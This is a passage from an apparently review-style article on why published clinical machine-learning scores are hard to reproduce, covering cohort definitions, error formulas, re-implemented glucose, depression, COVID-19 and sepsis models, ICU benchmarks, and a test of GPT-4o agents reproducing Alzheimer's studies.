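The published count can also be wrong. In *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, Fracarolli and Riezler (2026) predicted how doctors in a German intensive care unit would answer a daily questionnaire about each patient. An earlier version reported 3,020 encounters (individual admissions). When the researchers rebuilt the cohort, they could not get that number from any version of the split, and they corrected it to 2,789. The number of samples, which were pairs of consecutive days, stayed at 29,715. An outside team that had rebuilt this dataset perfectly would have counted 8% fewer encounters than the earlier version reported and might have blamed its own query. The researchers also found that their earlier split had put 24 patients in both the training and test sets, so they discarded every result from it. They now publish a table that follows the cohort from the raw records to the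 final split, and a script that regenerates the table.

Johnson and colleagues give only one reading of each paper, and another careful team might have made different guesses. In a later exercise, nine teams working from a single study description also built different cohorts. The size of any one gap therefore depends partly on who rebuilds the cohort. The main finding still holds, though. If careful readers who know the database can follow a description and arrive at a cohort twice the published size, the description does not determine the cohort, whoever made the mistake.

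Johnson and colleagues argue that public code is the simplest and most effective way to allow exact reproduction, because even a very detailed description can leave room for error. The tool ACES extends this approach by building cohorts from a machine-readable file of rules.

### How much a different cohort changes the result

The MIMIC study can't show how much the cohort affected the scores, because the model and its inputs also changed. The gap in cohort size is not a reliable guide to the difference in scores either. The kidney injury cohort had the largest relative gap, but its two AUROCs differed by only 0.006. The paper with random subsamples had no gap, but its AUROCs differed by as much as 0.193.

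Wang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect, because they repeated each original analysis on the rebuilt cohort. In 21% of the 150 studies, the original cohort was less than half or more than twice the size of the rebuilt one. The original and rebuilt estimates of treatment effects still agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.85, and agreement was about the same whether the difference in cohort size was small or large.

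This is encouraging but may not apply to prediction models. Most of these studies compared patients on one treatment with patients on another. A team that misreads an exclusion rule misapplies it to both groups, so part of the error may cancel out. An AUROC has no comparison group in that sense, since it depends on how hard the included patients are to rank. In the drug studies too, quantities without a comparison group were reproduced less closely. The original and rebuilt figures for the share of patients who had the outcome differed by more than 10 percentage points in 11% of cases. Measuring how much an AUROC changes would require keeping the model and its inputs fixed and changing only the patients.

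## Re-implementing published models

The creators of some datasets choose the patients and fix the split. A team that re-implements a model on one of these datasets has little to guess about the cohort, so any difference from the published score should come from the model, its inputs or the scoring.

Blood glucose prediction relies heavily on one public dataset, OhioT1DM, which covers 12 people and has an official split into training and test data. Many people with type 1 diabetes wear a sensor that records glucose every five minutes. Researchers train models on these readings to forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead, so the wearer or an automated insulin pump can act before the level gets too high or too low. In *Deep learning for blood glucose prediction*, Lu, Wagle and colleagues (2026) reviewed 67 papers from 2018 to 2025 that proposed deep learning methods for this task. Of these, 55.2%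 used OhioT1DM, and only 23.9% shared their code. Over 80% gave an error for the 30-minute forecast, which ranged from under 5 to over 25 mg/dL. The target range for glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dL. Models for the same task are unlikely to differ fivefold in quality, so some of the range in errors probably comes from how the teams set up and scored their tests.

### Two formulas for one error

The usual score is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. For a forecast 30 minutes ahead, it is

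RMSE₃₀ = √[ (1/N) Σᵢ (ŷᵢ,ₜ₊₃₀ − yᵢ,ₜ₊₃₀)² ]

where N is the number of forecasts in the test data, y is the measured glucose, ŷ is the forecast and t is the index time. Some models also output the readings in between, which makes six forecasts at five-minute intervals. A team led by Karagoz (2025) averaged the error over that whole sequence:

RMSE_seq = √[ (1/N) Σᵢ (1/L) Σⱼ (ŷᵢ,ₜ₊ⱼ − yᵢ,ₜ₊ⱼ)² ]

where L is the length of the sequence and j runs along it. Glucose changes little in five minutes, so the early steps are easy and pull the average down. Suppose a forecast is off by 4 mg/dL at the first step and by another 4 at each later step, so that it is off by 24 at 30 minutes. Its RMSE₃₀ is 24, but its RMSE_seq is only 15.6.

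Karagoz's team reported an RMSE of 15.96 mg/dL for their model. When Lu and colleagues reran it, they got 15.45 with the sequence formula but 22.06 at the 30-minute mark. Of the eight models they rebuilt, this one had the lowest published RMSE but the highest rerun RMSE at 30 minutes. A reader who compared the published numbers would therefore have picked the wrong model, even though nobody had made an arithmetic mistake.

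### Rerunning the eight models

All eight models came from papers that reported results on OhioT1DM. The teams led by Martinsson, van Doorn and Rabby used recurrent networks, which read the glucose record one step at a time. Li's and Deng's teams used convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the record. The teams led by Lee, Zhu and Karagoz used transformers, the architecture also used in large language models.

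Lu and colleagues followed McDermott's three tiers of reproducibility. For the technical tier, they reran each model under its published conditions, using the original team's code or, if there was none, the paper's description. For the statistical tier, they retrained every model on the training data from all 12 people and scored each one at the 30-minute mark. The table gives the errors in mg/dL.

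| Model | Code released | Published error | Rerun as published | Retrained on all 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martinsson 2019 | yes | 18.87 | 18.76 | 18.86 |
| Li 2020 | no | 19.28 | 20.34 | 19.31 |
| van Doorn 2021 | no | 18.83 | 20.22 | 19.20 |
| Deng 2021 | yes | 19.08 | 19.41 | 19.34 |
| Rabby 2021 | no | 18.57 | 20.35 | 19.78 |
| Lee 2023 | no | no RMSE | private training data | 19.78 |
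| Zhu 2025 | in part | 18.9 | 19.08 | 21.58 |
| Karagoz 2025 | in part | 15.96 (sequence) | 15.45 (sequence) | 20.27 |

Lu and colleagues judge the technical reproducibility to be good. They describe four reruns as close to the published error and the other three, Li's, van Doorn's and Rabby's, as slightly worse but within one standard deviation of it. Their numbers don't fully support the claim about those three. The rerun error for Rabby's model was 1.78 higher than the published one, which is more than the standard deviation of 1.68 that Rabby's team reported. Van Doorn's team reported no standard deviation, so the same comparison can't be made for its model.

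The test is also loose. Lu and colleagues don't say what the standard deviation measures, but it is probably the spread between patients, because the error for a single person in OhioT1DM ranged from 14.0 to 25.6 mg/dL across the eight models, which would produce standard deviations of about the published size. If so, a rerun could be 1.5 mg/dL worse for every patient and still pass, because the test compares that shift with the differences between patients. Both runs use the same patients, so it would be fairer to compare the errors patient by patient.

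A difference of 1.5 mg/dL is large in this field. Martinsson, Li, van Doorn and Rabby trained and tested on the same six people from OhioT1DM, and their published errors span only 0.71 mg/dL. Rabby's model had the lowest published error of the four and the highest rerun error, though Li's rerun error was only 0.01 mg/dL lower. Martinsson's model ranked third on published error and first on rerun error.

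Re-implementations also came closer to the published results when code was available. The four models with full or partial code came within 0.51 mg/dL of their published errors, and the three without code were 1.06 to 1.78 mg/dL worse. Seven models are too few to prove much, but the pattern makes sense. Lu and colleagues found that papers on complex models sometimes left many settings unreported, and a second team that has to guess these settings will usually choose worse ones than the team that tuned them. Zhu's and Karagoz's models had partial code, but Lu and colleagues found no full account of how the teams had filtered the data or built the inputs.

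Most of the 67 papers would probably do worse than these eight. Lu and colleagues chose papers with public code or detailed descriptions, and half of the eight had released at least some code. They also looked for published errors below 20 mg/dL, a cutoff that Karagoz's model met only because of its formula. Choosing papers for their good scores tends to include some lucky ones, which may be another reason five of the seven reruns came out worse than published.

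The retraining results need careful interpretation because Lu and colleagues changed more than the data. McDermott's statistical tier calls for resampling, but Lu and colleagues had only 12 people and chose to train on all of them instead. They also removed insulin, carbohydrate and step counts from Li's and Rabby's models, which had done better with glucose alone in the earlier reruns. Zhu's team had originally trained its model on a different dataset, and the model's error rose by 2.50 mg/dL after the switch. The errors of the recurrent and convolutional models changed by about 1 mg/dL or less. Under these common conditions, Martinsson's model, the oldest of the eight, had the lowest error. Lu and colleagues suggest that transformers need more training data than 12 people can supply.

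### The same models on other patients

To test conceptual reproducibility, Lu and colleagues retrained the eight models on two more public datasets. Errors on DiaTrend (53 people) were 4.89 to 5.97 mg/dL higher than on OhioT1DM. Errors on T1DEXI (63 people) ranged from 0.34 mg/dL lower to 2.51 mg/dL higher than on OhioT1DM. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models' conceptual reproducibility is limited.

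The difference in error probably comes mostly from the patients. Time in the target glucose range averaged 54.5% in DiaTrend, compared with 63.0% in OhioT1DM and 73.4% in T1DEXI, and glucose that swings widely is harder to forecast. Across the three datasets, the correlation between the forecast error for a person and measures of poor glucose control ranged from 0.38 to 0.63, so glucose control accounts for up to 40% of the variation in error. RMSE, like AUROC, therefore depends on who is in the cohort.

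Some of the change may come from how the data were split, though. In OhioT1DM the models were tested on people who also appeared in the training data, whereas in the other two datasets Lu and colleagues tested them only on people absent from the training data, which is usually harder. The split can't easily explain the whole rise on DiaTrend, because T1DEXI was split the same way and had a much smaller change. But T1DEXI also had its own selection rule, under which Lu and colleagues kept 63 of its 497 participants, requiring at least seven consecutive days of good sensor coverage and at least one recorded meal and insulin dose per day. People who log every meal may also control their glucose better, which would make the remaining group easier to predict.

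This matters when a paper claims that its model can forecast glucose for people with type 1 diabetes in general, especially since those with the least stable glucose may need the forecasts most. It does not contradict a paper that claims only a certain error on OhioT1DM.

### A depression model on newer records

A model's score can also rise on new data. Nichols and colleagues (2018) used British primary care records to predict depression in people aged 15 to 24, with separate logistic regressions for younger and older males and females. In *Replicability and reproducibility of predictive models for diagnosis of depression*, Nickson, Singmann and colleagues (2023) bought newer records from the same database and removed the period that overlapped with the original study. This left 107,043 cases of depression and 214,086 controls, which they compared on the same 54 candidate predictors. They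 could not also get the original records, so their study was a replication. Their budget for the new data alone was £17,000.

The original AUROCs ranged from 0.699 to 0.719 across the four groups. Nickson and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.880 to 0.887 when they refitted the models, and 0.845 to 0.870 even when they applied the original coefficients to the new records.

Nickson and colleagues conclude that the original work is largely reproducible and replicable, which is fair as a statement about which predictors matter. The predictors ranked similarly in both studies by strength of association with depression, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.93. The scores did not replicate, since AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.88 mean very different performance in practice. Nickson and colleagues tried six other machine learning methods on the new records, and the best beat logistic regression by only 0.005 to 0.015,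 less than a tenth of the difference that came from changing the records.

They suspect that doctors had changed how they recorded depression. In the original data, 5.9% of cases had a record of "low mood", compared with 25.7% in the new data. The figure for controls barely changed and stayed below 1%. New rules for British practices had set strict timetables for assessing patients after a diagnosis of depression, and doctors may have written "low mood" to avoid triggering them. If so, this predictor partly duplicates the label, and the model gets credit for predicting a diagnosis that a doctor has already partly made.

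Low mood can explain only part of the rise. When Nickson and colleagues removed it along with five other predictors closely tied to depression, the AUROCs fell by 0.038 to 0.067, to between about 0.82 and 0.85, which is still at least 0.10 above the original scores. Visits to the doctor may account for some of the rest. Patients with depression averaged 5.07 visits a year, compared with 1.53 for controls, and removing the visit count lowered the AUROC for females aged 15 to 18 from 0.886 to 0.828. The original team doubled the last six months' count for anyone who had been with their practice for less than a year, whereas the new data included visits to earlier practices. Nickson and colleagues did not test whether this difference in counting affected the score.

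Nickson and colleagues could not have attempted the replication properly from the published paper alone. Each predictor, such as anxiety, is a list of diagnosis and drug codes, and the paper did not include the lists. The original team supplied them on request. Nickson and colleagues write that without the lists, they would have had much less confidence that their analysis matched the original.

### A COVID-19 model that used the last blood test

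Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning-based model for survival prediction in patients with severe COVID-19*, studied 404 patients at a hospital in Wuhan, 191 of whom died. From 84 possible inputs, their algorithm selected three blood measurements, which they turned into a simple decision rule for predicting death:

- lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged tissue releases
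- C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation
- lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, as a share of all white cells

One widely cited study reported a model accuracy of more than 90%, but Coiera and Liu (2022), in *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, report that three outside teams could not robustly reproduce the model's performance. Three attempts to reproduce one model is unusual. Coiera and Liu cite a survey of research on clinical decision support in which only 0.3% of papers were replications, and half of those failed to reproduce the original findings.

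Three outside tests of the rule were published in 2021. Quanjel and colleagues tested it on Dutch patients, Dupuis and colleagues tested it in French intensive care, and Barish and colleagues reported that its clinical utility was limited. *Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19* (Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues, 2022) later scored the rule on the Wuhan, Dutch and French data, alongside a model that used only the patient's age.

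| Patients | Deaths / patients | Median lymphocytes, died / survived | Median CRP (mg/L), died / survived | AUROC of Yan's rule | AUROC of age alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 154 / 344 | 6% / 24% | 113 / 19 | 0.868 | 0.833 |
| Netherlands | 61 / 305 | 11% / 15% | 107 / 66 | 0.633 | 0.775 |
| France, intensive care | 42 / 116 | 9% / 9% | 146 / 136 | 0.552 | 0.645 |

In the Wuhan data, patients who died had very different blood results from survivors. In the French data, two of the three measurements barely differed between the groups, so a rule based on them could do little better than chance. Age alone had a higher AUROC than the rule in both European datasets, although the difference in the small French one was not statistically significant.

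Two choices by Yan and colleagues probably account for much of this. The first was to train and test their model on only each patient's last blood sample, although most patients had several during their stay. That sample might come from the final days or hours before a death, or from shortly before a survivor's discharge. A doctor using the model can't know which sample will be a patient's last, so the timing of the inputs gives the model information about the outcome, which is a form of leakage.

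The original data are public, so other researchers could measure the effect. Ferreira (2022), in *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value*, divided the patients at the median LDH. When the split used the first sample after admission, 9.4% of the lower group died, compared with none when it used the last sample. *Machine Learning Based Clinical Decision Support System for Early COVID-19 Mortality Prediction* (2021) reports that the rule's F1 was 0.97 one day before death or discharge and 0.68 17 days before. Yan's team had reported an accuracy of at least 90% on all days, but most of the samples were taken close to the outcome.

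The timing can't be the whole explanation. In Ferreira's analysis of the first samples, 73.2% of patients in the higher LDH group died, compared with 9.4% in the lower group, so LDH at admission was already informative in Wuhan. The range of patients probably mattered too. Of the 404 in Yan's study, 197 had pneumonia without severe symptoms when they arrived, and 151 were critically ill. These groups are easy to tell apart, and doing so helps a lot in predicting who will die. Everyone in the French data was in intensive care, so a model had to rank patients who were all very sick. The outside teams therefore fairly tested the rule as a general tool for COVID-19 patients, but their results don't show that anyone in Wuhan miscalculated.

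### AI agents as re-implementers

Re-implementing a study by hand is slow, which helps explain why few researchers do it. Dobbins, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-based agents for automated research reproducibility*, tested whether AI agents could do the work. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to run separate agents that planned the analysis, wrote code, and interpreted and criticised the results. The agents worked on five published studies of Alzheimer's disease and related conditions, all based on one American dataset. These were statistical analyses, not prediction models, and as far as Dobbins and colleagues knew, none had public code.

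The agents received each study's abstract and methods section, along with descriptions of the 15 to 30 columns that the researchers thought relevant. On average, the agents reproduced 53.2% of a study's findings. Across all five studies, they reproduced 25 of 35 findings (71%), which is higher than the average because they did better on the studies with more findings.

This is a generous measure of success. The agents could see the results they were trying to reproduce, because the abstracts contained them. Many of the findings also gave only a direction, such as that Hispanic patients had more depressive symptoms than white patients. All of these matched, but numerical results often didn't. One study found that 71.6% of white participants met a set of criteria for mild cognitive impairment, and the agents got 48.9%. Another found four clusters of symptoms, and the agents found 14. The agents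 also had a newer version of the dataset, which could explain small differences but probably not ones of this size.

The agents had less trouble with code than with statistical methods. Of their 55 attempts to run code, 26 failed, often because they had used the wrong column name, but they always fixed the error. Dobbins and colleagues judged the agents' statistical method acceptable in eight of 14 comparisons with the original. The agents handled common tests well but skipped some specialised analyses and replaced others with simpler ones. For example, they left out the original team's adjustments for age, sex and education in one regression. Two of the five original papers mostly referred readers to earlier papers for their statistical methods, and the agents did not have those earlier papers.

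The agents also had trouble with the cohorts. They were reminded to apply each study's inclusion and exclusion rules before any analysis, but Dobbins and colleagues report that the agents instead made assumptions based on variable names and the available data. Some of the mismatched numbers may therefore come from different patients. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that future agents look for a cohort definition that fits the published sample and report any remaining differences.

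A newer model would probably choose better statistics and make fewer coding errors. It would still need the earlier papers when the published study cites a method without describing it, and it would have to guess any exclusion rule that no paper states, as human re-implementers do.

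## Experiments that change the label or the patient sample

When a re-implemented model scores differently from the original, the patients, labels, inputs and code may all have changed at once, and outsiders can rarely separate their effects. A single team can isolate the effect of one choice by building several versions of a dataset from the same database, varying only that choice, and training the same models on each version. Apart from random variation, any difference in score then comes from that choice. The team can also keep the data fixed and change the model, then compare the size of the two effects. Papers usually present a new model's improvement as their main result, and a label choice that changes the score by more than that could hide the improvement or produce an apparent one.

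Changing only one choice is difficult because a new label often changes which patients qualify for the study. The label and the sample then change together unless the researchers keep the sample fixed.

### Three dates for the onset of sepsis

Sepsis makes a good test case because hospitals don't record when it starts. No test confirms the diagnosis, as *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* points out, so researchers work out the onset afterwards from what doctors ordered and measured. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, did this for patients in MIMIC-III in three steps:

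1. They looked for antibiotics, with at least two doses within 96 hours, so that a single preventive dose didn't count.
2. They looked for a blood culture taken close to the antibiotics. If the antibiotics came first, the culture had to follow within 24 hours. If the culture came first, the antibiotics had to follow within 72 hours. The earlier of the two became the time of suspected infection.
3. They searched from 24 hours before that time to 12 hours after it for a rise in the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems. The first time the score stood two points above its starting value became the time of organ failure.

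The Sepsis-3 definition requires both events, but it doesn't fix which of them marks the onset. Researchers have used three rules, which Cohen and colleagues call H1, H2 and H3:

- **H1:** sepsis starts at the time of organ failure.
- **H2:** sepsis starts at the time of suspected infection.
- **H3:** sepsis starts at whichever of the two comes first.

The rule also affects who is in the study. Cohen and colleagues excluded anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, and whether that happened depends on the rule. These three invented patients show the effect, with times in hours after arrival:

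| Patient | Organ failure | Suspected infection | Onset under H1 | Onset under H2 | Onset under H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 2 (excluded) | 10 | 2 (excluded) |
| C | 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 (excluded) | 3 (excluded) |

Patient A is included under every rule, but the labels differ between rules. The models estimated a risk every hour, which in the main experiment was the risk that sepsis would start within the next six hours. At hour 10, Patient A's label is positive under H2 and H3 and negative under H1. Patients B and C are included under some rules and excluded under others. H3 always uses the earlier time, so it excludes the most patients.

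Under every rule, Cohen and colleagues also excluded patients given antibiotics before intensive care, patients in the heart and chest surgery unit, patients admitted for planned surgery, and stays of under four hours or over 20 days. They used only records from the hospital's newer computer system because the older records often lacked antibiotic data. These restrictions left 867 to 2,178 admissions with sepsis, depending on the onset rule and how widely they searched for the rise in SOFA.

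### Changing the rule and changing the model

Cohen and colleagues trained three models under each rule. The first was gradient boosting. The second was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The third was a Cox model, a standard statistical method for estimating how soon an event will happen. All three used the same 38 measurements and 75 further variables calculated from them. The team put 85% of patients in the training set and the rest in the test set before applying the exclusions. These are the AUROCs on the test set:

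| Model | H1 (organ failure) | H2 (suspected infection) | H3 (whichever is first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.829 |
| LSTM | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.793 |
| Cox model | 0.799 | 0.844 | 0.780 |

Changing the rule but not the model moved the AUROC by 0 to 6 points (a point is 0.01), and changing the model but not the rule moved it by 1 to 5 points. The models ranked in the same order under every rule, but comparing scores across rules can reverse that order. The Cox model, the weakest of the three, scored 0.844 under H2, while gradient boosting, the strongest, scored 0.829 under H3. If different teams had published these two scores, a reader comparing them would have picked the weaker model.

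The rule also changes how useful the model appears on a ward. For each model, Cohen and colleagues set an alarm threshold that caught 85% of the positive hours in the training data. With the same network design, the LSTM then raised false alarms in 28% of negative hours under H2 and 48% under H3. A hospital would probably find 48% much harder to accept.

The published 95% intervals extend only about 0.01 either side of each AUROC, which looks narrow for a test set with between 140 and 317 sepsis admissions. If each patient were scored once, a standard approximation would give about 0.03 to 0.04 either side. Hourly scores add some information, but hours from the same patient resemble each other, so the intervals are too narrow if the resampling drew hours instead of patients. Comparisons between models on the same patients are less noisy, because both models are scored on the same easy and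 hard cases. Even so, a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 in the table could be noise, while the gaps of 0.06 are harder to dismiss.

### Separating the label from the sample

Cohen and colleagues say their main result shows the effect of the onset definition "with everything else fixed", but the exclusions also changed, as with Patients B and C. They tested this by retraining the H1 and H2 models on only the patients who remained after the H3 exclusions, which are the strictest. All three rules then had the same patients and differed only in their definition of sepsis onset.

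| Model | H1 | H2 | H3 | Range across rules | Range before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.832 | 0.851 | 0.829 | 0.022 | 0.040 |
| LSTM | 0.796 | 0.805 | 0.793 | 0.012 | 0.063 |
| Cox model | 0.785 | 0.795 | 0.780 | 0.015 | 0.064 |

Keeping the patients the same across labels reduced the range by about four-fifths for the LSTM, three-quarters for the Cox model and a little under half for gradient boosting. For the LSTM and Cox models, most of the apparent effect of the label therefore came from which patients were dropped. Cohen and colleagues say this in their results, although in their abstract they attribute the variation to the definition of onset.

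On the same patients, the choice of model also mattered more than the choice of rule, reversing the earlier result. The best and worst models differed by 4.7 to 5.6 points, and the best and worst rules by 1.2 to 2.2 points. The Cox model under H2 now scored 0.795, well below gradient boosting under H3 at 0.829, so the misleading comparison between the two disappears. The experiment still supports the warning against comparing scores from different papers, because those papers will usually have applied their own exclusions. It gives much less support to the claim that the exact hour of onset matters more than the model.

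Most of the change was under H2, where the LSTM lost 5.1 points, compared with only 0.9 under H1. The patients whom H2 had kept and H3 removed were like Patient B, whose organs were failing on arrival but whose doctors suspected an infection only later. Such patients look very ill from the first hour, so a model can probably flag them easily. The remaining differences between the rules may also come partly from the sample. The models learned only from the hours before onset, so even when the patients are the same, an earlier onset leaves fewer hours of data for each septic patient.

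Cohen and colleagues widened the definition of suspected infection to include samples other than blood cultures, and the AUROC fell by 1.3 to 3.7 points across all nine combinations of model and rule. They also varied how far before and after the suspected infection they looked for organ failure, which changed the cohort size considerably but barely affected the models' performance. As with the rebuilt MIMIC cohorts, the number of patients a choice adds or removes is a poor guide to its effect on the score.

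The experiment covers one hospital and three models, and it used only one method to fill in missing values. SOFA also depends partly on laboratory tests that hospitals usually run once a day, so the time of organ failure is imprecise under every rule. SOFA now has a successor, SOFA-2, which *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) used at three sites, so future teams will also have to say which version their labels come from. Anyone repeating the 2024 experiment can start from the public code, *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions influences predictive performance of machine learning* (2021), which includes label extraction.

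### Filtering the records

The filters that Subedar and colleagues tested change the inputs or the sample, but not the label. Their software works with MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU, an archive of more than 200,000 intensive care stays from many American hospitals, but they focused on MIMIC-III. For each hospital admission, they arranged the first 24 hours of seven vital signs in a grid of 168 cells, one per vital sign per hour. From this grid, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted death in hospital and whether the patient would spend a total of more than three days in intensive care. They applied each filter separately to the raw data and compared the result with no filtering.

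The filters do three different things:

- Seven of them remove impossible values, one vital sign at a time, such as an oxygen saturation above 100%. The team also tested all seven together.
- One fills each gap with a weighted average of the three nearest hours that have a value.
- Three drop whole admissions. Besides the filter already described, which drops patients with two empty hours in a row, one drops an admission if any vital sign is missing for ten hours in a row, and another does so if at least 10% of the 168 cells are empty.

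The 10% rule may remove many ordinary patients. If nurses take a patient's temperature every four hours, 18 of the 24 temperature cells are empty. Those cells are 10.7% of the grid, so the admission would fail the test even with complete readings for the other six vital signs. The patients who remain would be those whose temperature someone had a reason to check more often.

Subedar and colleagues found that this filter raised average heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation among patients who died and lowered them among survivors. Accuracy for predicting death rose slightly, and macro F1, the average of the F1 for deaths and the F1 for survivors, rose notably. They conclude that the filter made the problem artificially easier. By contrast, removing all the impossible values slightly lowered performance on the prolonged-stay task.

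They show the sizes of these effects only in bar charts, so the results can't be compared with the 0 to 6 points in the sepsis experiment. The charts also use accuracy and F1 instead of AUROC, and accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts death when only about 10% of the patients died.

A bigger problem is how Subedar and colleagues scored the patients whom a filter removed. They write that they assigned patients to test groups before filtering and scored every version of the data on the same patients. But three of the filters delete patients, and a deleted patient has no filtered record to score. There are two ways to handle this, and they measure different things.

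The team could score the deleted patients from their unfiltered records. The test would then be equally hard for every filter, and a higher score would mean that the filtered training data had produced a better model. The team could instead score only the remaining patients, which would change the test. Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and a filter removes 200 patients, including 160 the model was right about. The same model is then right about 740 of the remaining 800, so its accuracy rises from 90% to 92.5%. Only this second method fits the conclusion that filtering makes the task easier, but the description of the experiment fits the first.

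Their test for whether a filter has changed the problem is also too sensitive. They use McNemar's test, which takes the patients whom one model gets right and the other gets wrong and checks whether the split is too uneven to be due to chance. They treat a p-value below 0.0001 as a sign that the filter has fundamentally changed the task. But with about 46,000 admissions from MIMIC-III, even trivial differences can produce a p-value that low. If two models disagreed on 500 patients and one was right about 300 of them, the p-value would be about 0.00001, yet their accuracy would differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

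The experiment shows that routine cleaning can change a dataset in ways that depend on the outcome, and that the same filter can affect two tasks differently. It doesn't show how much a published AUROC would change. There is also some evidence that data preparation sometimes makes little difference. Without extra filters, the team's own pipeline and MIMIC-Extract, a widely used pipeline that fixes many of these choices in advance, led to comparable performance.

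### Cohorts and inputs compared with models

*Yet Another ICU Benchmark (YAIB)*, by van de Water, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), claims most directly that these choices matter more than the model. It concludes that the choices of dataset, cohort definition and preprocessing each have a major effect on results, often larger than that of using a state-of-the-art model. YAIB is a software framework that builds the same prediction tasks from several intensive care databases, including MIMIC-IV, eICU, the Dutch AmsterdamUMCdb and HiRID from the University Hospital of Bern.

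Their clearest evidence is again about sepsis. They predicted sepsis in MIMIC-IV under definitions from three earlier papers and got these scores:

| Definition from | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Seymour and colleagues, 2016 | 0.792 | 0.061 |
| Moor and colleagues, 2021 | 0.809 | 0.177 |
| Calvert and colleagues, 2016 | 0.892 | 0.093 |

The AUROC varies by ten points, more than in any of the comparisons by Cohen and colleagues. The best definition also depends on the metric, since Calvert's has the highest AUROC but Moor's has almost twice its AUPRC. A model that ranks patients at random has an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence, so a definition that labels more cases as sepsis has a higher baseline. Neither metric shows which definition is medically better. The ten-point difference probably doesn't come from the labels alone, because a new definition can also change which patients are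 included, as it did in the sepsis experiment on MIMIC-III.

The choice of training hospital had an effect of similar size. Van de Water and colleagues trained a GRU, a type of recurrent network, to predict death in intensive care. The AUROC was between 0.839 and 0.876 when they trained and tested it on the same database, and 1.6 to 8.7 points lower when they trained it on one of the other three databases. The task was the same throughout, so two papers with the same definitions could still report quite different scores if one tested its model at a new hospital.

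An older benchmark on the Bern data gives a rough check of how the task definition affects the score. *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2021) also used a GRU to predict death in intensive care from the first 24 hours, and reported an AUROC of 0.900. YAIB's GRU scored 0.848 on the same hospital's records. The difference of 0.052 is much larger than the range across all the models in the older benchmark, which scored from 0.888 to 0.908.

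Part of the gap may come from the minimum stay, which was 30 hours in YAIB and 24 hours in the older benchmark. As in the invented database, leaving out the earliest deaths should lower the score. But the two benchmarks also prepare the data differently. For example, Yèche and colleagues used readings at five-minute intervals. Comparing two published numbers can't separate these causes, so controlled experiments are needed.

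Yèche and colleagues did run one such experiment on the inputs, keeping the patients, labels and split the same. They first gave gradient boosting only the most recent value of each measurement, then added the lowest, highest and average past values and how often staff had taken the measurement. The added inputs raised its AUPRC from 0.546 to 0.626, which moved it from the worst method in the benchmark by this metric to the best. Logistic regression scored 0.581, and the four neural networks scored between 0.600 and 0.610.

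Part of this difference arises because the neural networks received the whole history, while gradient boosting without the summaries received data from only a single moment. But a paper introducing a new neural network could easily use gradient boosting with the weaker inputs as its baseline, and readers would conclude that the network was better by 5 to 6 points. Switching from one neural network to another changed the AUPRC by at most one point.

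Model differences can also be large when the data are held fixed. Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025), in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, used YAIB to fix the cohorts and the mortality task while they compared models. Their main model was a transformer that first learned to forecast patients' measurements on two databases and then learned to predict death on a third. They compared it with the same design trained only on the third database, and with a plain transformer trained the same way. With 9,000 training stays, the AUPRCs were:

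| Database for predicting death | Pre-trained | Same design, no pre-training | Plain transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.436 | 0.371 | 0.271 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.388 | 0.384 | 0.189 |
| eICU | 0.352 | 0.316 | 0.146 |

The two designs without pre-training differ by 10 to 20 points, far more than the models differed in the Bern benchmark. This difference is partly due to preprocessing, because the plain transformer can't handle missing values and the team filled them with averages, while the other design handles them directly. The benefit of pre-training is harder to judge on the two MIMIC databases. They come from the same hospital and overlap in time, so unless the team removed shared patients, pre-training may have already included some of them. The eICU result largely avoids this problem, and pre-training still added 3.6 points there.

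The YAIB conclusion therefore depends on which models are compared. Well-tuned models with equally good inputs often differ by a point or two, and changing the cohort or definition can easily shift scores by more than that. The conclusion is less accurate when one of the models is badly suited to the data. Published claims of progress probably involve the first kind of comparison more often, because new models usually compete with strong existing ones.

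### When a different choice is reasonable

Much of this variation is legitimate. Doctors and researchers need different definitions for different purposes, and a change in the score isn't evidence that anyone made a mistake. Of the three onset rules, H2 suits a hospital that wants a warning before its doctors suspect an infection, while H1 suits one that wants to anticipate organ failure. Cohen and colleagues think H1 makes the most clinical sense, because sepsis is by definition organ failure caused by the response to an infection. They also warn against adopting H2 because of its higher scores, since the models are only better at predicting that particular time.

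*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested one commercial model under three definitions of sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.89 under the definition built for research, 0.94 under the one for hospital quality reporting and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance.

Teams sometimes have to change the label because their data lack the necessary records. Moor and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning*, combined 156,309 stays from several databases, some of which had no records of cultures. For those, they inferred an infection from repeated antibiotics, as a team in Berlin later did, because they would otherwise have had to leave out whole hospitals. They also excluded antibiotics, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure from the model's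 inputs, so that it wouldn't predict sepsis from signs that doctors were already treating it. This may well lower the score, but it makes the model more useful. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI in sepsis care, notes that large datasets often lack the measurements needed to calculate SOFA, and suggests a simplified version that uses more common ones.

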